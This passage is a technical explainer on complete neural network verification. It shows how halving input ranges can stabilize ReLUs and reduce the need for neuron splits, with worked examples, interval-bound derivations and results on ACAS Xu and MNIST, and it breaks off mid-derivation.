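# How input splits stabilize ReLUs and shrink the need for neuron splits

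## ReLU phases, input boxes and the two kinds of split

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network meets a requirement on every input in a given set. Unlike testing, which checks only selected inputs, verification covers the whole set, which is usually infinite. A verifier returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input on which the network violates the requirement. A verifier is complete if it always returns one of the two, given enough time.

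Most verifiers work on networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output zero for a negative signal and pass a positive one through unchanged. Each ReLU is either off or on, and a network whose ReLUs never switch is easy to analyse. A complete verifier divides a hard problem until each part is easy, either by halving the range of one input or by treating the "on" and "off" cases of one ReLU separately. Splitting an input can make some ReLU splits unnecessary, because a ReLU that switches somewhere in a wide range of inputs may never switch in a narrower one.

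### The problem in standard form

Each neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant. This is its pre-activation, z, and the ReLU outputs max(0, z). The inputs under study form a box, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each input, or equivalently by a centre and a half-width. The property to be verified is a condition on the outputs, for instance that one score exceeds all the others.

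*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) puts all such problems into one form by appending layers to the network so that it has a single output f(x), and the property holds exactly when f(x) is positive for every x in the box. A requirement such as "output 1 minus output 2 exceeds 3" becomes one more layer, with weights 1 and −1 and constant −3. The verifier then only has to determine the sign of the minimum of f over the box.

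That minimum is hard to find. Gradient descent can find low values of f but cannot prove that no lower value exists. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

### Active, inactive and unstable

A verifier starts with bound propagation, which uses the bounds on the inputs to compute bounds on every pre-activation z, layer by layer. The simplest version is interval arithmetic. To compute the lower bound l, it pairs each positive weight with the lowest value of its incoming signal and each negative weight with the highest. For the upper bound u, it does the reverse. The value of z always lies between l and u, but this interval may be wider than the range z actually covers.

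The two limits sort the ReLUs into three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is active on the whole box and its output equals z.
- If u ≤ 0, it is inactive on the whole box and its output is 0.
- If l < 0 < u, it is unstable, because the limits leave its phase open.

Active and inactive ReLUs are both stable. Whether a neuron is stable depends on its weights, the box and how tight the limits are, so the same neuron can be unstable in one box and stable in a smaller box inside it.

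When every ReLU is stable, the network has no switching left in it. Each active neuron copies its weighted sum, each inactive one contributes nothing, and a chain of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The whole network collapses to f(x) = a·x + c for some fixed list of coefficients a and a constant c. Its minimum over the box takes one line to compute. Each input goes to whichever end of its range lowers the output, which gives

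a·m + c − (|a₁|h₁ + |a₂|h₂ + … ),

where m is the centre of the box and h₁, h₂ and so on are the half-widths. This value is exact, so its sign settles the property.

A single unstable ReLU leaves two linear maps to check, one for each phase. An activation pattern labels every ReLU in the network as active or inactive, so a network with U unstable ReLUs can have up to 2^U patterns. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) notes that stabilizing k more neurons divides the worst-case number of subproblems by 2^k. In later measurements, actual solving time is also related to the number of unstable ReLUs.

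The worst case is far from typical. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 patterns, about 2 × 10^90, yet Katz and colleagues settled most of their properties on networks of that size. Much of the saving came from ReLUs that became stable without being split. The solver recomputed bounds as it went, and often, after it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the new bounds fixed all the rest. On one property, which they proved for 41 networks, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47, and there were about 1.5 million splits in total.

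### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

Trying both phases of every unstable neuron is expensive, so a verifier first tries an approximation. It replaces the ReLU by a relaxation, a set of linear constraints that contains every value the ReLU can take and some that it cannot. The tightest one for a single neuron considered in isolation is a triangle. On a graph with z across and the output x upwards, the ReLU is a bent line that runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then climbs to (u, u). The triangle adds a straight edge from (l, 0) to (u, u) and takes in everything between that edge and the bent line:

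x ≥ 0,  x ≥ z,  x ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This triangle also follows from the exact encoding of the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The encoding gives each unstable ReLU a variable δ, which is 0 when the ReLU is inactive and 1 when it is active, and requires x ≤ uδ and x ≤ z − l(1 − δ). Bunel and colleagues show that if δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints on x and z reduce to the triangle.

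The approximation error is the height of the upper edge above the true ReLU. To the left of zero the ReLU outputs 0, so the height is u(z − l)/(u − l), which grows as z rises. To the right the height is u(z − l)/(u − l) − z, which simplifies to −l(u − z)/(u − l) and falls as z rises. The largest gap is therefore at z = 0, and it equals

−lu/(u − l).

For a fixed width u − l, the gap is largest when zero is the midpoint of the interval, where it equals a quarter of the width. An interval from −4 to 4 has a gap of 2, while an equally wide interval from −1 to 7 has a gap of only 0.875. The gap shrinks to zero as either limit approaches zero, and a stable ReLU has no gap because the verifier uses the exact line.

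The gap directly affects the final bound. To compute a lower bound on the output, a verifier must use the upper edge of the triangle for each neuron that lowers the output. The bound propagation formulas from Zhou and colleagues include −lu/(u − l) as a constant offset, multiplied by the neuron's outgoing weight. Moderate gaps across many unstable neurons can add up and make the bound too low to prove anything.

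### Branch-and-bound on a two-neuron network

When a lower bound is too low to prove the property, complete verifiers use branch-and-bound. The verifier takes a subproblem from a list of open ones and computes a lower bound on the output there. If the bound proves the property, that subproblem is finished. If not, the verifier looks for an actual input that violates the property, and stops if it finds one. Otherwise it splits the subproblem in two and adds both parts to the list. When the list is empty, the property holds everywhere.

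Bunel and colleagues illustrate their methods on a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLUs, a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂). The output is y = −a − b, and the task is to prove that y > −5. (The true minimum is −4, at the corners where both inputs are 2 or both are −2.) Suppose that the verifier uses nothing better than interval arithmetic and splits only inputs:

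| x₁ | x₂ | Range of x₁ + x₂ | Lower bound on y | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | −8 | halve x₁ |
| −2 to 0 | −2 to 2 | −4 to 2 | −6 | halve x₂ |
| −2 to 0 | −2 to 0 | −4 to 0 | −4 | proved, both ReLUs stable |
| −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 2 | −4 | proved, both ReLUs unstable |

The right-hand half, with x₁ between 0 and 2, is a mirror image, so the run takes seven subproblems. In the last row, neither ReLU is stable, but their ranges have shrunk enough for the bound to pass, so a verifier can finish without stabilizing every neuron.

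The same verifier can split on neurons instead. If it assumes that a is inactive, then a = 0, b is at most 4, and y ≥ −4. If it assumes that a is active, plain intervals still allow b to reach 4, and the bound stays at −8. A second split, on b, resolves this case. With b inactive the bound is −4, and with both active the two sums cancel and y is exactly 0. That makes five subproblems. A more careful verifier would detect that x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 forces b to be inactive, and would skip the second split.

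Better bounding can also make splitting unnecessary. The triangle relaxation gives a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − x₁ − x₂)/2. Adding them gives a + b ≤ 4 on the whole box, which proves the property in the first step.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) works through a network with four ReLUs where even the triangle relaxation is not tight enough to prove the property. The first lower bound is −7, but the proof needs at least 0. The relaxation also gives a spurious counterexample, which lies in the region the triangle adds and which no real input produces. Four neuron splits finish the proof with five parts at the end, compared with the 16 needed to check every ReLU pattern.

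### What each split changes

An input split divides the range of one input in two, usually at the midpoint, and leaves the other inputs unchanged. The simplest rule for choosing that input, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes among others, is to take the one with the widest range. Both parts are boxes, so the verifier can rerun the same bound propagation on each, and the bounds on every neuron in every layer can tighten. Some ReLUs may become stable as a result, though no particular one is guaranteed to.

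A neuron split picks one unstable ReLU. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, write its two parts as {x = 0, l ≤ z ≤ 0} and {x = z, 0 ≤ z ≤ u}. Each part is linear, so the split always removes the triangle for that neuron. Its effect on all other neurons depends on how well the verifier uses the new condition on z, which usually cuts across the box at an angle. Bunel and colleagues point out that it is hard to tighten limits for the layers before the split neuron this way, whereas a smaller box easily tightens limits at all layers. Unlike halving a box, neuron splits can also contradict each other and leave a part that contains no inputs, which the verifier then has to recognize.

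Along any one branch, a verifier can split each neuron only once, so the network is linear after at most U neuron splits. The verifier can halve the same input indefinitely, though, and the network may never become linear.

### Five inputs against 784

Two benchmarks show how much the number of inputs matters. The first is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Early designs used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Katz and colleagues recount that an array of 45 small networks could replace it and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and six layers of 50 ReLUs. It scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and selects the one with the lowest score. An input box describes a set of encounters. A typical property to verify is that the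 network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead.

Researchers still use these networks to compare tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report 186 ACAS Xu instances, each with a 116-second limit. In 2017, Reluplex needed more than four days of computing for a single property on 41 of the networks and ran out of time on the other four.

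The second benchmark is robustness on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the network has 784 inputs. The box contains every image whose pixels all stay within some distance ε of a given original, and the property holds if the network assigns the same digit to all of them. Bunel and colleagues use two convolutional networks with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs, while the 2026 competition includes fully connected networks with seven layers of 250 ReLUs.

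Halving every input once produces 32 boxes for ACAS Xu and about 10^236 for MNIST. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) splits only neurons because of this "curse of dimensionality". The experimental results of Bunel and colleagues mostly fit this pattern. Their best input-splitting method solved 98.4% of the ACAS Xu properties within an hour, while Reluplex, which splits neurons, solved 79.3% in two hours. But most of that lead came from tighter bounds and a good choice of input, and a neuron-splitting method with equally tight bounds did nearly as well as simply halving the widest input. On the easier MNIST properties, the same input-splitting method fell far behind an MILP solver, but several neuron-splitting tools solved none within 100 seconds. The neuron-splitting tool that did well combined bounds that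 were quick to compute with a good rule for choosing neurons.

The number of inputs therefore does not alone determine which kind of split to use, and some current tools use both on the same problem. When a verifier halves an input's range, a few ReLUs may become stable in the smaller box and never need splitting there, but the verifier then has two boxes to check. How far can input splits reduce the need for neuron splits, and how much extra computation do they require?

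## How halving an input fixes first-layer neurons

The effect of an input split is easiest to work out in the first hidden layer, where each neuron computes a weighted sum z of the inputs. Inputs in a box vary independently, so every term of the sum is at its lowest at one corner of the box and at its highest at the opposite corner. Interval arithmetic therefore gives the exact range of z. This means that a first-layer neuron classified as unstable does switch between active and inactive somewhere in the box, and a short formula determines which input splits will fix it in one state.

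### The stability condition

Take a neuron z = w·x + b, where w is its list of weights and b is its constant. Let c be the centre of the box and r₁, r₂ and so on its half-widths. At the centre, z equals w·c + b. Moving input i from the centre to one end of its range changes z by |wᵢ|rᵢ, so the furthest z can get from its central value is

R = |w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + …

The interval for z runs from w·c + b − R to w·c + b + R. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the same rule for a whole layer, in which the weights map the old centre to the new one and their absolute values map the old half-widths to the new ones.

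The neuron is unstable if zero lies strictly inside this interval. Let m = |w·c + b|, the distance between zero and the central value of z. Zero is inside the interval when m is less than R, so the neuron is stable exactly when

m ≥ R.

### What one cut does to the interval

Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, describe halving a box as moving one of its faces to the centre. This makes the effect on z easy to follow. If wᵢ is positive, the upper limit of z depends on the upper face of input i, and the lower limit depends on the lower face. If wᵢ is negative, it is the other way round. Moving one face therefore changes only one limit of z, by |wᵢ|rᵢ. If the parent's interval runs from l to u, the intervals in the two children are

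l + |wᵢ|rᵢ to u,  and  l to u − |wᵢ|rᵢ.

To fix the neuron, the limit that moves has to reach zero. The limit nearer to zero is R − m away from it. In the child where that limit moves, which is the more favourable of the two, the neuron becomes stable exactly when |wᵢ|rᵢ is at least R − m, or equivalently

m + |wᵢ|rᵢ ≥ R.

Half of this gain comes from the narrower range, which lowers R by |wᵢ|rᵢ/2. The other half comes from the new centre, where z is further from zero by the same amount.

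The condition can also be written in terms of two quantities that other authors use. Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, a method for finding the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs, work with each input's share of a neuron's range, |wᵢ|rᵢ/R. Halving an input with share S multiplies the width of the interval by 1 − S/2. (Their networks apply polynomials instead of ReLUs, but z in the first layer is the same weighted sum.) Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, define the polarity of an unstable ReLU as (l + u)/(u − l). It is 0 when zero is the midpoint of the interval and approaches 1 or −1 as zero approaches either end. For a first-layer neuron, the absolute value of the polarity is m/R. Dividing the condition by R then gives a simple test: halving an input fixes the neuron in one child when

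share of the input ≥ 1 − |polarity|.

A neuron's input shares add up to one, so each is small when the neuron depends about equally on many inputs. With five equal shares of 0.2, as an ACAS Xu neuron might have, one cut fixes any neuron whose polarity is at least 0.8 in absolute value. An interval from −1 to 9 exactly meets this threshold. With 784 equal shares, the threshold rises to about 0.9987, and an interval of the same width would have to start no lower than about −0.006. Wu and colleagues found that, in practice, cutting one input at a time worked reasonably well on networks with few inputs, but fixing ReLUs this way became increasingly hard as the number of inputs grew.

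A neuron can also be unstable on a wide box with many inputs because of a tiny part of the box's volume. Albool and Shoukry consider a neuron with 1,024 inputs, equal half-widths and random Gaussian weights. If inputs are drawn uniformly from the box, all but about 6 in 100,000 give a z in the middle 9% of its interval. A neuron with polarity 0.5 would have the same phase on nearly the whole box. It is still unstable because z changes sign near a few corners, and halving a single input hardly ever removes all of them.

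### Why at most one child benefits

The inputs where z = 0 form a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two inputs and a plane when there are three. The neuron is active on one side and inactive on the other. The neuron is unstable on a box exactly when this hyperplane passes through the box's interior.

Halving an input cuts the box with another hyperplane, perpendicular to that input's axis. The two children together fill the parent, so a boundary that runs through the parent's interior also runs through the interior of at least one child, unless it coincides with the cut. That happens only when the neuron depends on the halved input alone and switches at its midpoint, as a neuron that computes x − 0.5 does for x between 0 and 1.

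The interval formulas give the same result. In the less favourable child, the limit further from zero starts at a distance of m + R from zero and moves inward by |wᵢ|rᵢ, which is at most R. The limit can therefore reach zero only if m = 0 and |wᵢ|rᵢ = R, which is the same exception.

Except in that case, an input split stabilizes a first-layer neuron in at most one child. This also holds when the cut is not at the midpoint, although moving the cut can change which neurons it stabilizes.

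A neuron split divides the box along the neuron's own boundary, so that neuron is stable in both parts. *Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses this guarantee in its tool, LayerSAR. The tool always works in the earliest layer that still has unstable neurons and splits the one with the widest interval. Each split therefore leaves each part with at least one fewer unstable neuron.

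### Four neurons on a square

A small example shows both kinds of split at work. Let the inputs x and y each range from 0 to 1, and let the first layer have four neurons (from here on, the letters a to d refer to these neurons):

- a = 3x − 2y
- b = 4x + y − 3.1
- c = x + 2y − 2.6
- d = y − x

Neuron a comes from a worked example by Yin and colleagues, and neuron d from one by Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*. All four are unstable on the whole square. Both half-widths are 0.5, so the condition from above can be checked directly:

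| Neuron | m | R | Movement needed, R − m | Movement from halving x | Movement from halving y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| b | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| c | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| d | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Halving x should fix b and c in one child each, while halving y should fix only c. Neither cut moves a limit far enough to fix a or d. The intervals confirm this:

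| Neuron | Whole square | x from 0 to 0.5 | x from 0.5 to 1 | y from 0 to 0.5 | y from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −2 to 3 | −2 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 3 | −1 to 3 | −2 to 2 |
| b | −3.1 to 1.9 | −3.1 to −0.1 (inactive) | −1.1 to 1.9 | −3.1 to 1.4 | −2.6 to 1.9 |
| c | −2.6 to 0.4 | −2.6 to −0.1 (inactive) | −2.1 to 0.4 | −2.6 to −0.6 (inactive) | −1.6 to 0.4 |
| d | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | −1 to 0.5 | −1 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
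| **Unstable** | **4** | **2** | **4** | **3** | **4** |

Cutting x fixes neurons b and c in the left half, because their boundaries lie entirely in the right half of the square. For the same reason, the right half gains no stable neuron. The four boundary lines divide the whole square into nine regions, and the network's first layer is linear in each. All nine regions extend into the right half, but only three extend into the left. The verifier still has to check the harder right half, which reduces what the split saves overall.

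The result also depends on the neuron's weight on the input that the verifier cuts. The two inputs have equal ranges, but b has a weight of 4 on x and only 1 on y. Halving x moves one of b's limits by 2, which is just enough to fix b, while halving y moves one by only 0.5, which is too little. Neuron c is easy to fix with either cut because its boundary cuts off only the top right corner of the square, which is 4% of the area. Neuron d is hard to fix because its boundary is the diagonal, which passes through both halves whichever input is cut. Later cuts do not easily fix d either.

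A neuron split on any of the four leaves at most three unstable neurons in each part. If the verifier also works out what the new condition implies for the other neurons, it does better:

| Neuron split | Unstable in the inactive part | Unstable in the active part |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, c (d must be active) | b, c, d |
| b | a, d (c must be inactive) | a, c, d |
| c | a, b, d | a, d (b must be active) |
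| d | b, c (a must be active) | a, b, c |

For instance, if a is inactive then 3x ≤ 2y, so y is at least as large as x and d is active. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) calls such a link a dependency. The paper's tool, Venus, looks for dependencies during the search and adds them to the MILP as constraints. Each one rules out a quarter of all activation patterns. The four neurons here have two dependencies, between a and d and between b and c. Together they rule out 7 of the 16 patterns, which leaves the 9 that correspond to regions of the square.

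Halving x produces the part with the most neurons fixed by simple interval arithmetic, leaving only two unstable, but it also produces one where all four remain unstable. Neuron splits spread their benefit more evenly. The two kinds of split also suit different neurons. Wu and colleagues prefer to split neurons with polarity near 0, because the two subproblems are more likely to be equally hard. Halving an input is least likely to fix those neurons. Neuron c, with a polarity of about −0.73, is a poor choice for a neuron split by this rule, but halving either input fixes it in one of the two parts.

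### Choosing which input to cut

The benefit of halving an input depends on the weights, so a verifier needs a rule for choosing which input to halve. Halving the widest one takes almost no computation, but the choice doesn't take the weights into account. On the unit square, x and y are equally wide, so this rule doesn't determine which to halve.

To choose which input to split, Venus halves the box along each input in turn, computes the stability ratio in both children, and picks the input with the highest average ratio. In the four-neuron example, halving x gives ratios of 0.5 and 0, averaging 0.25, while halving y gives 0.25 and 0, averaging 0.125, so Venus would split x. The test requires two rounds of bound propagation per input, or 10 rounds for an ACAS Xu network and 1,568 for an MNIST image.

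Counting stable neurons misses some of the progress. In the right half of the square, all four neurons are still unstable, but their intervals are narrower. Rubies-Royo and colleagues propose a rule that takes this into account. For each input, it estimates the limits l and u of every neuron after a cut and adds up −l × u over the unstable ones, then chooses the input with the lowest total. The total is zero only when every neuron is stable. For first-layer neurons the estimates are exact, because each limit changes in proportion to how far the face moves.

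| Box | Unstable neurons | Sum of −l × u |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 4 | 13.93 |
| x from 0 to 0.5 | 2 | 3.50 |
| x from 0.5 to 1 | 4 | 4.93 |
| y from 0 to 0.5 | 3 | 7.84 |
| y from 0.5 to 1 | 4 | 10.08 |

By this measure, the right half of the square ranks better than the bottom half, even though it has one more unstable neuron. Most of the difference comes from b, whose interval is still −3.1 to 1.4 in the bottom half. The triangle relaxations support the same ranking, with their largest gaps adding up to about 1.8 in the right half and 2.0 in the bottom half.

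Rubies-Royo and colleagues tested their rule on ACAS Xu against an earlier one based on gradients. The earlier rule multiplies the width of each input by a bound on how fast the outputs can change with it, and splits the input with the largest product. This picks the input with the most influence on the output, but splitting that input doesn't always remove the most relaxation error. The new rule was faster on eight of the ten properties. On property 3, it reduced the subproblems from 464 to 164 and took 36% as long. On property 8, which covers a single network, it produced more subproblems (245 instead of 95) and took about 22% longer. The new rule scores neurons in every hidden layer, so the experiment tests more than the first-layer effect.

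### Cutting along a neuron's own boundary

Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, combines the two kinds of split. It divides the input space like an input-splitting verifier, but it can cut along a neuron's boundary instead of perpendicular to an axis.

They illustrate the idea with a network that computes the larger of x and y as x + max(0, y − x). Its only unstable ReLU is neuron d from the example above. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. On the whole square, the upper edge of the triangle gives a bound of 1.5. Halving the range of x lowers the bound to about 1.17 in the left half and 1.33 in the right, which is still too high in both. Splitting the square along y = x instead completes the proof. The output is x + (y − x) = y where d is active and x where it is inactive, and neither x nor y can exceed 1.

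To make such a cut, DCut rotates the coordinate system so that one new axis points in the direction of y − x. The diagonal cut is then perpendicular to that axis, and the verifier can run ordinary bound propagation on a box in the new coordinates. A linear programming solver finds the limits of that box. In this example, the box has twice the area of the triangle it encloses, and the bound there is still 1.5. DCut therefore records that d is now stable, returns to the original coordinates and computes the bounds again, which gives 1.

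On ACAS Xu, Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, a tool that halves one input at a time. DCut needed fewer subproblems in about 94% of the instances. On one instance of property 3, it finished with 64 verified subproblems, while ReluVal needed 33,000. Some of this difference may come from DCut's tighter relaxation and its reuse of bounds from earlier subproblems. However, DCut was faster than ReluVal in only about 12% of the instances, because it has to solve linear programs to find the new box after each cut, while halving an input takes almost no computation.

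## How the effect spreads to deeper layers

A neuron in the second layer or beyond receives the outputs of earlier ReLUs, so a narrower input box affects it only indirectly, in two ways. The signals reaching it vary less, which narrows its interval even if every earlier ReLU is still unstable. Some earlier ReLUs may also become stable, and the verifier can then replace their triangle relaxations with exact lines. The size of each effect depends on how the verifier computes its bounds.

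### Half-widths layer by layer

The half-width rule from the first layer also applies to deeper ones. If W is the layer's table of weights and r lists the half-widths of the incoming signals, the pre-activations have half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute value of each weight. As *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) sets out, the verifier then applies the ReLU to both limits. An active neuron passes on its full half-width and an inactive one passes on zero. An unstable neuron passes on the interval from 0 to u, whose half-width of u/2 is smaller than the original (u − l)/2. A ReLU therefore never widens an interval, and the half-widths in layer k are at most

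|Wₖ| … |W₂| |W₁| r,

where r now lists the half-widths of the box. Halving every input halves this maximum in every layer, and halving one input removes half of that input's contribution.

Interval arithmetic is exact in the first layer, but in deeper layers it ignores that signals share inputs. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) illustrates this "dependency problem" by subtracting an interval from itself. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. The problem gets worse when the result of one step feeds the next, as in a deep network.

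*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) derives the error of interval arithmetic for two layers with no ReLUs between them. If every input has half-width ε, the exact half-widths of the outputs are |W₂W₁|ε, while interval arithmetic gives |W₂||W₁|ε around the same centre. Interval arithmetic takes absolute values before multiplying the weights, so positive and negative terms can't cancel.

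This error can grow exponentially with depth. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) calls this the wrapping effect and analyses it for layers that only rotate their input. Suppose a network has two inputs that range over a square, each layer rotates its input by 45 degrees, and every ReLU is active. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square, and the next layer rotates that whole box. After eight layers, the true set is the original square again, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. Offsetting this growth with input splits alone requires halving each input four times, which produces 256 boxes.

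### Bounds written in terms of the inputs

Many verifiers reduce the dependency problem by storing two linear functions of the inputs for each neuron, a lower bound and an upper bound on z. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced ReluVal, shows that such functions stay exact through weighted sums. The only error comes from unstable ReLUs. The verifier finds l and u by evaluating the two functions over the box, using the same formula as for a network with no unstable neurons.

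Kern and colleagues give an example in which two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1. Two unstable ReLUs have outputs of at most ½x₁ + ½x₂ + 1 and ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1, and a deeper neuron adds these outputs and subtracts ½. The x₂ terms cancel, so the deeper neuron is at most x₁ + 3/2, and therefore at most 5/2. Interval arithmetic uses only the range of each ReLU output, 0 to 2, and gives an upper bound of 7/2.

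If the earlier ReLUs are stable, they add no relaxation error. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with an input v between 0 and 1 and two neurons that compute v + 2 and 2 − v. Both neurons are always active, so their sum is exactly 4, but interval arithmetic only places it between 3 and 5.

Fixing an earlier neuron as active therefore helps more with linear bounds than with interval arithmetic. In interval arithmetic, the verifier passes on only the neuron's lower and upper bounds. With linear bounds, it can replace the triangle relaxation with the neuron's exact dependence on the inputs and carry that into the next layer.

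Unlike interval bounds, linear bounds can become looser on a smaller box. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, many verifiers use 0 as the lower line if u is smaller than |l|, and z otherwise. Kern and colleagues use an adapted form of this rule. Suppose a neuron computes p = ReLU(x) − x + 0.5 with x between −2 and 4. On the full range, u is larger than |l|, so the verifier uses ReLU(x) ≥ x and correctly finds p ≥ 0.5. In the left half, where x runs from −2 to 1, the verifier uses ReLU(x) ≥ 0 instead. The lower limit on p drops to −0.5, and the verifier now counts the neuron as unstable.

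Bounds that hold on a box also hold on every part of it, so a verifier can keep bounds from loosening after a split by using the tighter of the old and new ones. Hjort and Rezine do this for every neuron in DCut, and Kern and colleagues also include a step that ensures bounds only tighten on smaller subproblems.

### A cascade from two neurons to a third

The four-neuron example on the unit square shows how stability spreads. Add a second-layer neuron that reads b and c:

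q = ReLU(b) + ReLU(c) − 1.

| Box | ReLU(b) | ReLU(c) | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0 to 1.9 | 0 to 0.4 | −1 to 1.3 |
| x from 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 (inactive) |
| x from 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.9 | 0 to 0.4 | −1 to 1.3 |
| y from 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.4 | 0 | −1 to 0.4 |
| y from 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.9 | 0 to 0.4 | −1 to 1.3 |

Splitting x at its midpoint makes b and c inactive in the left half. They then output zero, so q is constant at −1 and stable without a split of its own. Any later neuron that takes input only from q is also constant there. The five neurons have up to 32 activation patterns on the whole square, but at most four in the left half, where only a and d remain unstable.

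The split doesn't help in the right half, because q reaches its maximum of 1.3 at the corner where x and y are both 1. Halving y instead fixes c in the bottom half and lowers q's upper limit there to 0.4, which isn't low enough to fix q.

A neuron split can also start a cascade. In the branch where b is inactive, q is at most 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 and must be inactive. In the branch where b is active, q can still have either sign.

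Splitting on q itself does less for the layer before it. Assuming that q is active means that ReLU(b) + ReLU(c) ≥ 1. Since ReLU(c) is at most 0.4, ReLU(b) must be at least 0.6, so b must be active. But the verifier has to reason backwards from q to find this out, because another forward pass over the same box gives the same limits for b and c as before. Bunel and colleagues point out this difficulty with neuron splits, and input splits avoid it.

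### Real and apparent instability

Neuron q is unstable on the whole square because it really does take both signs there. Other deep neurons are unstable only because their limits are loose. Consider

s = ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(x − y) − 1.2.

At most one of the two ReLUs is positive at any point, so s equals |x − y| − 1.2. On the unit square, s lies between −1.2 and −0.2 and is always inactive. Interval arithmetic allows both ReLUs to reach 1 at once, so it bounds s between −1.2 and 0.8.

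| Box | y − x | x − y | Computed limits for s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −1.2 to 0.8 |
| x from 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | −1 to 0.5 | −1.2 to 0.3 |
| x from 0.5 to 1 | −1 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | −1.2 to 0.3 |
| Both from 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.2 to −0.2 (inactive) |
| x from 0 to 0.5, y from 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | −1.2 to −0.2 (inactive) |

The other two quarters mirror these, so splitting both input ranges in half proves that s is inactive everywhere. Where x and y are both small or both large, the two earlier ReLUs are still unstable, but their ranges have shrunk enough for the proof to work. Where one input is small and the other is large, both earlier ReLUs are stable.

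One cut fixes a first-layer neuron in at most one child, but this rule doesn't apply to apparent instability. Halving x lowers the upper limit of s by 0.5 in both children, because each child excludes some of the impossible combinations that interval arithmetic had allowed. If the constant in s were −1.5 instead of −1.2, this single cut would fix the neuron in both children.

The same rule applies to real instability in deeper layers. If a neuron's pre-activation z takes both positive and negative values on a box but is stable in both children, z must be zero everywhere on the cut between them. Otherwise, z remains unstable in at least one child, however tight the bounds are.

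A verifier can't easily tell which kind of instability it is dealing with, because a direct check would mean considering every value that the pre-activation can take. To see how much the choice of limits matters, Xiao and colleagues counted unstable ReLUs under three bounding methods. For one of their MNIST networks, with each pixel allowed to change by 0.1, the average counts per image were:

| Bounding method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
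|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 61.1 | 188.4 | 70.0 |
| Intervals that cancel terms through active ReLUs | 61.1 | 186.0 | 43.4 |
| The exact verifier's own bounds (linear programs) | 61.1 | 185.3 | 31.7 |

Interval arithmetic and the linear programs give the same count of unstable neurons in the first layer, where intervals are exact. In the third layer, 70 of the 100 neurons appear unstable under interval arithmetic, but more than half of those are actually stable. The true share may be higher, because the linear programs also rely on relaxations. Across the six MNIST networks in the comparison, interval arithmetic overcounted unstable neurons by less than 2% in the second layer and by 12% to 129% in the third.

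The middle row of the table also shows a cascade. The method in that row improves on plain intervals only where a ReLU is known to be active, because there it can merge the neuron's weights with those of the next layer. This merging alone removes about 27 of the 38 extra unstable neurons in the third layer.

### What the verifier has to recompute

Deeper layers benefit from these gains only if the verifier updates their bounds after a split. It can re-evaluate each neuron's stored linear functions on the smaller box, which captures the narrower input ranges but keeps the triangle relaxations computed for the larger box. Alternatively, it can propagate the bounds again from the inputs, which also replaces those triangles with smaller ones or with exact lines.

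Neuron q shows the difference. On the whole square, the upper edges of the triangles for b and c give

q ≤ 1.65x + 0.65y − 1,

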